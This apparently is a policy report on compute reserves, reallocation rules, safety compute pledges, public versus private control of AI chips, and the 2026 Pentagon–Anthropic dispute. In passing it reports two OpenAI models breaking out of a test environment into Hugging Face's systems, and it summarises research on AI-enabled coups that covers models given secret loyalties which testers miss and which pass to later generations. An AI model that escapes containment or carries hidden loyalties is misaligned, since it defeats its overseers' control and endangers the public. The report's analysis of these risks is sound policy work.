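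| Extra chips made for each 1% rise in price | Delay if the reserve takes 5% | Delay if the reserve takes 20% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 days | 88 days |
| 0.5% | 10 days | 42 days |
| 1.5% | 5 days | 20 days |

The top row fits the first year or two best, because new chip factories take years and billions of dollars to build. Output can still jump in that time, as when Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped twice as much computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second, by Epoch AI's estimate. But Broadcom probably ordered those chips long before, and they may have used factory space that other designers wanted. Over several years the lower rows become more realistic, especially since Sastry and colleagues want the reserve to pay market prices so that chipmakers keep building factories. Those prices make the reserve easier for chipmakers to accept, but they also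 reduce how much it slows AI development.

The leading developers would lose less time than these averages suggest. Epoch AI expects the compute of OpenAI and Anthropic to grow about fourfold this year, doubling every six months. At that rate, a 20% cut would set them back two months instead of three. They could also outbid other buyers. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. Universities and small companies would be more likely to go without compute.

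Better methods also make AI more capable without more chips. If they doubled every nine months what each chip could achieve, a 20% cut would delay overall progress by about six weeks. The actual delay would be somewhat longer, because researchers with fewer chips for experiments would find improvements more slowly.

A company can cause a similar delay on its own. This summer two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. OpenAI then imposed a two-week pause on some of the training for models it planned to release, and put its largest planned run of that kind on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

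A reserve in one country would also not include chips elsewhere. Because the United States has about 72% of the world's compute, an American reserve that held 20% of the country's chips would hold about 14% of the world's. Developers could rent some of what they lost from data centres abroad, and Chinese companies would not slow down. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress and favours slowing it, estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped completely. If that is right, the United States would not lose its lead because of a three-month delay.

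### Rules on how companies use their own chips

No government has built a reserve to slow AI. Recent proposals have mostly concerned how companies use the chips they already have. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a slowdown, but did not ask any company to slow down yet. By September, Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk were saying that development needed to slow (Huamani and Chan 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*).

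The AI Futures Project wants the government to make each leading company use at least 70% of its compute for outside customers and 25% for safety research that it publishes. That would leave at most 5% for making models more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives a milder example, in which capabilities research falls from 66% of a company's compute to 20%, while customers get 51%.

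Dean and Larsen's example would cut that research compute by 70%. By the formula above, this would cause a delay of more than 15 months. To cause the same delay, a reserve would have to withhold 70% of the world's chips, which would also reduce the supply to ordinary customers. Rules about how compute is used can therefore slow AI far more than any reserve a government is likely to buy.

Such rules work only if someone can check them. Dean and Larsen propose that companies log the GPU-hours of each workload, along with details such as the model and data it used, and publish the totals. They argue that this alone would not catch a determined cheat, but that stricter auditing could limit the error to about 6%. A company could exploit one loophole by paying an outside customer to produce training data, so that its own research appeared in the log as customer service. AI Futures Project proposes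 closing this loophole by forbidding companies to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data.

Agreements between countries need stronger checks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the computation used in a training run and track chips to verify compliance.

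### How much compute safety and defence could use

A public reserve would need far fewer chips to support good uses of AI than to slow everyone else down. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its research compute in one week of July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). If the company had the 1.2 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimated for December and used half of them for research, 6% of that half would be about 36,000 H100-equivalents, or 20 times the capacity of the National AI Research Resource.

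Testing models for dangers would take less compute. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main office for testing AI models, at least $84 million a year. Even if CAISI spent all of it renting H100s, it would get about 3,500.

For cyber defence, IFP proposes free compute for the people who protect critical infrastructure. It also suggests using AI to rewrite hundreds of millions of lines of insecure open-source code in Rust, a programming language that prevents many common flaws. Rewriting 500 million lines of ten tokens each would take about 2.8 million GPU-hours if the AI produced 100 tokens for every one it kept and each accelerator generated 50 tokens a second, the earlier figure for a very large model.

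| Use | Assumed amount of work | H100s running for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research | One company at Anthropic's July share | 36,000 |
| Model evaluation | CAISI's whole proposed budget spent on rent | 3,500 |
| Cyber defence | 500 million lines of code rewritten | 320 |
| Medicine | 1,000 drug searches of a million GPU-hours each | 114,000 |

These uses add up to about 154,000 accelerators, less than a sixth of the million in a 5% reserve. The estimates are rough, but even a tenfold error in the code project would hardly change the total. In practice, these projects would run short of programmers to check the rewritten code, and of capacity for laboratory tests and trials of new drugs, before they ran short of accelerators.

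Safety research is also short of people. IFP counts barely 50 people in the world working on technology to verify how others use their chips. If each safety researcher could keep 100 accelerators busy, a million accelerators would need 10,000 researchers. AI agents that run experiments on their own could ease this shortage. Anthropic estimated that AI-driven research already used about 12% of its research compute in the same week.

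Monitoring can use much more compute because it grows with the activity it covers. OpenAI's new system for watching its riskiest work adds about 20% to the compute cost of that work, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Monitoring a million accelerators at that rate would take another 200,000. But the developer should bear this running cost, and a government that supplied the chips would be subsidising the risky work.

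### Promises of compute for safety

In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to a team working on how to control AI systems smarter than people. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the team who said it never received anything close to that amount. Executives routinely refused its requests for more GPUs, and the company disbanded the team in less than a year.

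One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the last year. Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the promised compute would have become a much smaller share of its total. The company's data centre capacity roughly tripled each year from 2023 to 2025, so 20% of the 2023 total would have been about 2% of the 2025 total. A useful promise would state a share of current compute, the type of chip and a date for each delivery.

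Other commitments have been in money. OpenAI gave $7.5 million in February to a research fund created by Britain's AI Security Institute, according to Business Today (2026). That would rent about 310 H100s for a year at October's prices. The institute's guaranteed share of Britain's public machines is more secure than a company's promise, because its researchers do not have to ask the company's executives for computing time.

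ptd (2026), in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that companies agree now to give safety 25% of their compute once models reach a set score on an index of AI capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 169. A trigger of this kind lets companies make a commitment before it costs them much. The 25% itself has a weak basis, since ptd takes it from the share of a nuclear plant's capital cost that goes on safety and not from what safety researchers could use.

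### Research that serves every purpose

A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and a better product. AI Futures Project expects most research to mix the two, and doubts that a regulator could separate them. It proposes making companies publish their safety research and most of the code behind it, so that a company that used the allowance to improve its products would also help its competitors. But companies might then keep their best models and code out of the experiments, which would make the findings less useful.

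The 25% for safety would still benefit capabilities somewhat. The group's projection assumes it would advance them as much as another 5% of compute. This doubles the effective amount from 5% to 10%, which shortens the slowdown by nine months according to the delay formula.

Public compute may also add nothing to safety research. IFP suggests that CAISI subsidise compute for companies' safety teams. If a company would have given its team the same chips anyway, the subsidy frees those chips for other work. This is less likely with university groups and independent testers, because few of them could have bought the compute themselves.

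### Officials with a brake and an accelerator

Sastry and colleagues call allocation a blunt tool because officials have to know in advance which projects will do good and which will do harm. The same company often does both. The power to decide every six months who gets chips would also attract lobbying from every large buyer, and officials could use it to reward friends or punish critics.

The US government's recent record gives some reason for concern. Nolan reports that in two months the Trump administration restricted some leading models and released others with few rules or little transparency, and that Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were unavailable for several weeks. AI Futures Project argues that a fixed share for every company is harder to abuse than case-by-case judgements because it treats all companies alike. The reserve that Sastry and colleagues describe would lack this protection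 if its managers could refuse individual buyers.

A reserve built to slow AI could also speed it up. If the managers held 20% of the world's compute and released it all at once, private developers' compute would rise by 25% and the three-month delay would disappear. If they held half, private compute would double. Developers would also have better methods by then, so they could do more with the chips than when the government bought them. AI Futures Project similarly worries that if an international agreement collapsed, unused compute could cause very rapid progress.

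The current administration would be more likely to use a reserve to speed up AI than to slow it down. Huamani and Chan describe a White House that does not want to lose its lead over China, and President Trump has resisted calls to slow down. In late September he and the heads of AI companies signed a voluntary safety pact while also backing the expansion of data centres (Rozen and Holland, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data center expansion*). Congress could require any reserve to release its chips gradually to prevent a sudden jump, but a later Congress that wanted faster progress could repeal the limit.

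## Should frontier compute be under public or private control?

If a government bought 5% of the world's accelerators, companies would still own most of the rest and decide who trains the most capable models. Some scholars want the public to have much more of that power. Control of frontier compute means deciding who may use the largest clusters, on what terms, and when they must stop. An owner has most of this power, but a regulator or a large customer can have some of it, so public control does not always require public ownership.

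In *The National Security Case for Public AI*, a Vanderbilt University paper, Sitaraman and Pascal (2024) call for "public AI". They want the government to own and run some of the things AI depends on, such as data centres and models, alongside private ones, and to regulate AI companies much as it regulates electricity utilities. They are replying to the view that the United States must rely on a few lightly regulated companies to stay ahead of China.

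### The case for public control

Everyone who builds AI needs chips and data centres, but few firms supply them. Sitaraman and Pascal describe the hardware market as a monopoly or close to one, and say only a few companies can afford to build large clouds. Epoch AI estimates that five companies owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, which supports their view. Some owners also compete with their customers, as SpaceXAI does when it rents data centres to Anthropic. These owners could refuse or overcharge a rival, just as a railway that owned a coal mine could refuse or overcharge other mines. Sitaraman and Pascal would separate the businesses or make the owner serve everyone on equal terms, as was done with railways.

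In *A critique of the call for public AI*, Lockwood (2024), who works in AI infrastructure, disputes that competition is weak and describes a fierce race among companies that had no clear path to profit. Anthropic and OpenAI reached the front of that race while owning very little hardware. Public ownership would not escape concentration either, because a government's clusters need chips from the same few suppliers, as Davies and Vipra point out. Concentration hurts universities and small firms that cannot sign billion-dollar contracts, but rules on access might help them more than a government cluster would.

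Markets also supply too little of public goods, which benefit people who do not pay for them. Sitaraman and Pascal contrast the billions of dollars spent on choosing which advertisements people see with the much smaller effort to improve veterans' benefits. Lockwood replies that better benefits software is an application, while most of the money for a public AI system would go to infrastructure that companies have already built. The amount of compute needed supports Lockwood's argument, because safety research, model testing, cyber defence and drug searches could together use about 154,000 accelerators by the earlier estimate, less than 1% of the world's stock at the end of 2025. A government can pay for that much compute without controlling the largest clusters.

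Public ownership does not guarantee public benefit. Davies and Vipra found that most public compute programmes mainly serve researchers, and that pursuing national competitiveness can conflict with supporting more varied uses. At the largest sites, the most important market failure is probably underinvestment in security, because a company that spends heavily to protect its models from spies may fall behind rivals that do not.

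Voters can remove a government but not a company's chief executive. In a press release from the Economic Security Project, Sitaraman warned that the government depends on a small number of companies that might not share the country's interests. Sitaraman and Pascal cite Elon Musk's control of the Starlink satellite network during the war in Ukraine as an example. They argue that a public system would be free from conflicts of interest and the whims of powerful private citizens. Lockwood calls this claim absurd in a country where private money pays for election campaigns and some officials abuse their positions.

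Accountability also depends on what voters can see. Intelligence agencies' budgets are secret, so citizens could not judge how the agencies used a classified cluster. Elections come years apart, so a training run that takes weeks could finish long before voters can respond to it. But courts can enforce constitutional rights against a government, and those rights mostly do not bind companies. A customer banned for criticising an AI provider may win a First Amendment case if the provider is the government, but has no such claim against a company.

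### The case against public ownership

A public cluster would have trouble staying at the frontier. Matching Colossus 2's 1.5 million H100-equivalents would cost about $50 billion at the price of Nvidia's new Blackwell systems, more than the Pentagon's whole $46 billion request for AI infrastructure. The cluster would take two years to build, and by then larger private sites, such as Microsoft's in Wisconsin, would have overtaken it.

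Lockwood thinks hiring would be harder than buying. Sitaraman and Pascal expect a "more affordable mission-driven staff" to build public systems and judge private ones. Lockwood replies that most taxpayers would not consider the leading laboratories' employees affordable, and that the government would lose them unless it offered competitive pay, a clear mission and a workplace that suits its best people.

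The Energy Department's laboratories offer a partial answer, since they are publicly owned but run by contractors. UT-Battelle operates Oak Ridge, and firms such as Hewlett Packard Enterprise build the machines. Lockwood presents this as proof that the government need not do everything itself. The arrangement also shows that public ownership can work with private staff, although these laboratories have never tried to match the largest commercial AI clusters.

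Opponents of public control worry more about political interference when the government owns the only machines large enough for a project. A president could cut off a university whose research embarrassed the White House, or favour a company that had helped in the campaign. Peer review protects small users of today's programmes, but a training run that fills a whole cluster for months would need approval from senior officials. A project that one administration approved could lose its machines under the next.

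### Compute and the risk of a coup

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes a more serious danger in combining military force with the strongest AI. Anyone seizing power today needs the cooperation of soldiers, civil servants and others, many of whom may refuse. AI that could replace them would remove that obstacle. The argument concerns AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, cyberattack and strategy, and that could do the physical work of soldiers through robots.

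Davidson and colleagues identify three ways frontier AI could help people seize power. A head of state could make military and government systems obey one person. The leader of an AI project could build in a secret loyalty. Testers might miss it, and each generation of AI could pass it to the next. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan a takeover.

Compute determines how many of these systems a leader could run at once. Davidson and colleagues assume that an H100-equivalent does 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, that owners use 40% of this, and that AI becomes as efficient as a human brain. Estimates of the brain's speed range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. Applied to Colossus 2, their method gives:

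1.5 million × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 40% ÷ 10¹⁷ = 12,000 human-equivalents

The lowest estimate of the brain's speed gives a figure of 120 million. The range is too wide to be much use for prediction, but even the lower figure is a large staff for one person to command in secret.

If a government owned the largest clusters, one leader would control both this workforce and an army. Supporters of public control can reply that private concentration carries a similar danger, and Davidson and colleagues agree. They name company leaders, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to stage such a coup. A chief executive who commands no troops could give models secret loyalties and then sell them to the armed forces.

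The number of independent projects matters more to this argument than whether they are public or private. Davidson and colleagues think the danger is much higher if one project is far ahead of the others. With several projects, more leaders might try to seize power, but each would face rivals with comparable AI and a reason to expose the attempt. They therefore want governments to buy military AI from several suppliers and ensure that no single person directs enough of it to stage a coup. They advise against a single centralised project unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. If a government builds one anyway, they want several groups to share access to its AI and authority over its decisions.

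### Forecasts and proposals of nationalisation

Some forecasters expect a centralised project. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have some form of project to build human-level AI, because it would not leave such a powerful technology to start-ups. He expected companies to join through contracts or a joint venture, much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin work for the Pentagon. The forecast has two years left to run. The government has moved towards reviewing models and buying chips, but it has not taken over a developer.

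In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended an AI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. It proposed long contracts and funding for AI and cloud companies, which would have kept their machines. Others want public ownership for democratic reasons. Davies and Vipra cite the British think tank Common Wealth, which argues that the public should own AI itself so that people can decide how the technology develops. The closest proposal in Congress is Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to take half the shares of the large AI companies.

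If a government bought OpenAI and Anthropic at the valuations reported this summer, it would pay about $1.8 trillion and get very little compute, because both companies rent it. It would acquire their models and contracts, but their staff could resign. To control the machines, it would have to buy from the five large owners. At $25,000 per H100-equivalent, the chips they held at the end of 2025 would cost about $350 billion. That estimate excludes buildings and power equipment, but older chips would cost less.

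A president could not simply seize privately owned compute. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not take over steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress, and the Constitution requires the government to compensate owners for property it takes. A series of exclusive government contracts would raise fewer legal problems and could have much the same effect. Voters would also find it harder to notice, since no single vote or law would mark the change.

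### A public option beside private firms

Sitaraman and Pascal propose a public option that would compete with private companies rather than replace them, much as public universities give people an alternative to private ones. It would include government data centres, models that agencies train on them, and staff who can run both. They regard the National AI Research Resource as a start, but too small and too dependent on companies to be truly public. Dodge adds that a president could justify buying GPUs for a public cloud by pointing to the risk of cyberattacks on private ones.

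Suppose the public option had 200,000 H100-equivalents, 1% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, and charged only their cost, about $1.20 an hour. With the market price at $2.74, as it was in October, far more people would apply than it could serve, so managers would have to ration the hours. If private demand falls by 0.5% for each 1% rise in price, as in the earlier estimates, 1% more supply would lower the market price by about 2%, or five cents. The drop would be smaller if other buyers would otherwise have bought the chips. A public option of this size would help the people it admitted but put little competitive pressure on the companies.

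Government agencies could gain more, because an agency that can move some of its work to a public machine can refuse a bad contract, and its engineers know what the work should cost. This benefit depends more on good staff than on many chips, so Lockwood's objection about hiring fully applies to it.

Governments have tried other arrangements too. According to Vanderbilt Law School's *VPA Releases New Paper on the Global Rise of Public Artificial Intelligence*, Sitaraman and Karun Parek studied public AI in nine countries and sorted the programmes into four groups: outsourced provision, networked collaboration, fusion of state and company, and public options. Davies and Vipra recommend combining public compute with separate measures against market concentration, and protecting the design of public compute from industry lobbying.

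The regulatory half of the proposal would reach further because it would apply to private machines. Lockwood objects that electricity customers cannot easily switch to a foreign power station, while AI companies can move abroad if American rules become too strict. Chip export controls and limited electricity make moving harder than Lockwood suggests, but large data centres are already under construction in the Gulf states.

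### Public help in return for security

The think tank IFP would use the companies' need for electricity to win concessions from them. It proposes Special Compute Zones, where the federal government would speed up permits and help finance new power plants so that companies could quickly build clusters of at least 5 gigawatts. In return, companies would have to protect their models against the best foreign hackers.

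The main attraction is getting power sooner, rather than getting it cheaply. IFP put the cost of an H100 with its share of the data centre at about $45,000, or $11,250 a year over four years, and electricity at only about 5% of that. At October's rent, a year's wait for power would cost the owner of an H100 up to $24,000 in lost income, more than 40 times its yearly electricity bill. New transmission lines take about ten years on average to build, so a government that can shorten the wait has a strong negotiating position.

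Linking this help to security corrects the market failure described earlier. If every company in a zone has to meet the same standard, none falls behind its competitors by meeting it. The government also has expertise that companies lack, because its intelligence agencies know how foreign spies work.

However, the public would take on a financial risk. IFP notes that power plants usually take longer to pay for themselves than an AI data centre lasts. If a tenant left after five years, taxpayers who had financed its power plant might need to find another customer. IFP also favours federal land partly because local governments have less control there, which would speed up construction by giving nearby residents less say.

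A zone would not spread control of compute. The 5 gigawatts IFP proposed was about 50 times the size of the largest AI cluster at the time, and is still nearly five times the size of New Carlisle. At 0.7 kilowatts per chip, that would power about 7 million H100-equivalents, more than a third of all those sold by the end of 2025. The companies would own these machines and decide what to train on them. If the government wanted a say in how the machines were used, as well as in their security, it would have to ask before the power plants were built, because it would have less bargaining power once the site was running.

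### Regulation without ownership

Congress could also regulate the owners of compute without buying any itself. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), published by the AI policy publication Transformer, compares three proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December. Each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up tests of leading models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

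| Proposal | Main difference |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for harm their models cause to others by unintended actions, and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

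Regulation costs far less than a public cluster and applies to every leading developer. Requiring approval before release would not address the risk of a coup from inside a company, because executives could use a model without releasing it. On-site evaluators would be more likely to notice this, but most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months. The regulator would also belong to a department whose secretary the president can fire, so its decisions could become political even though the government would not own the compute.

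### The Pentagon, Anthropic and the NSA

A dispute in early 2026 tested these positions. The Pentagon asked to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans, which it said violated fundamental rights, or fully autonomous weapons, for which it said AI was not yet reliable enough. In February the department moved to cut the company off, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated it a supply-chain risk under two laws. The designation barred it from military contracts.

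The NSA, a Pentagon agency, kept using Anthropic's technology while the Pentagon argued in court that the company's tools endangered national security. In April, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the NSA was one of about 40 organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The Next Web's *The US blacklisted Anthropic as a security threat* reports that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, authorised the agency to continue because the chip shortage had left it without an alternative.

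The US government can already shut down a leading AI model without owning the chips or passing a new law. In June it ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company complied by disabling them for all customers. Parts of the NSA lost Mythos 5 as a result, though the agency may have kept earlier versions, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). The order came ten days after President Trump created a voluntary system for testing models before release (Winnipeg Free Press, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, 2026).

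The policy continued to change over the summer. *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (Sanger, Volz and colleagues, 2026) reports that in mid-July the Air Force told military contractors to remove Anthropic's products from weapons and control software by 1 September, then within a month told them to disregard the instruction for the time being. Senior NSA officials had argued that without Mythos it would be much harder to repair weaknesses in the Pentagon's own systems.

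The courts have disagreed. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one of the designations (Weinger, 2026, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*). Lin ruled that the Pentagon was free to choose its supplier but had illegally punished a critic, and noted that it had kept seeking work with Anthropic while calling the company a danger. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one (Defense News, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*). The majority accepted Hegseth's argument that a model with too many restrictions might shut down during a military operation. Anthropic petitioned the court on 13 October, and Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) expects all its judges to rehear the case.

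### What owning the chips would have changed

If the intelligence agencies had owned enough modern accelerators, they could have chosen from more models but would have had little more power over any one of them.

| Problem in 2026 | Effect of owning the chips |
|---|---|
| The NSA could not run rival models on classified networks | Solved, if the developers agreed to license them |
| Anthropic refused two uses | None, because the limits came from the contract and the model |
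| The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a risk | None, because the label applied to the supplier |
| Parts of the NSA lost Mythos 5 | Little, unless officials exempted copies already installed |
| Officials feared a sudden shutdown | Some protection from the company, but not from a model that refuses a task |

The agencies would still have needed outside experts. *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a report that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA.

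The agencies could use their own chips to run open models, which anyone can download and modify without the developer's permission. This is the main way ownership would have reduced Anthropic's bargaining power. But the best open models are some months behind the leading closed ones, and the NSA wanted Mythos because it was ahead. To get a frontier model without private restrictions, the government would need to train its own, with a cluster and staff comparable to a leading company's.

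The dispute gives supporters of public control a good answer to Lockwood's 2024 question of when a major technology company had ever withheld an important product from the government over a policy difference. Anthropic withheld Claude for two uses but was willing to supply it for others, and it was the Pentagon that tried to end the relationship altogether.

Opponents of public control can point out that the government caused most of the disruption. It banned the supplier, exempted its own agency from the ban and then interrupted that agency's access with a separate order. A public owner run by the same officials could have been just as erratic. Anthropic's refusal also limited military use of AI, which a government-owned developer would have found much harder to do. Davidson and colleagues recommend writing such limits into government contracts, and think technical enforcement would make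 the limits harder for one leader to remove.

Having several suppliers would have eased the dispute for both sides. The Pentagon could have chosen a company whose terms it accepted, as Lin said it was free to do, and would have had less reason to fear that one company's restrictions could stop an operation.

But if suppliers compete on how few limits they set, the Pentagon can get the terms it wants by changing supplier. George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026) summarises the view of Jessica Tillipman, a scholar of government purchasing, that contracts between the Pentagon and technology companies are increasingly setting the rules for military AI in place of laws. Anthropic's two limits, on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, bind only the customers that sign its contract. A law on these uses would bind the Pentagon whichever company's model it used and whoever owned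 the chips.
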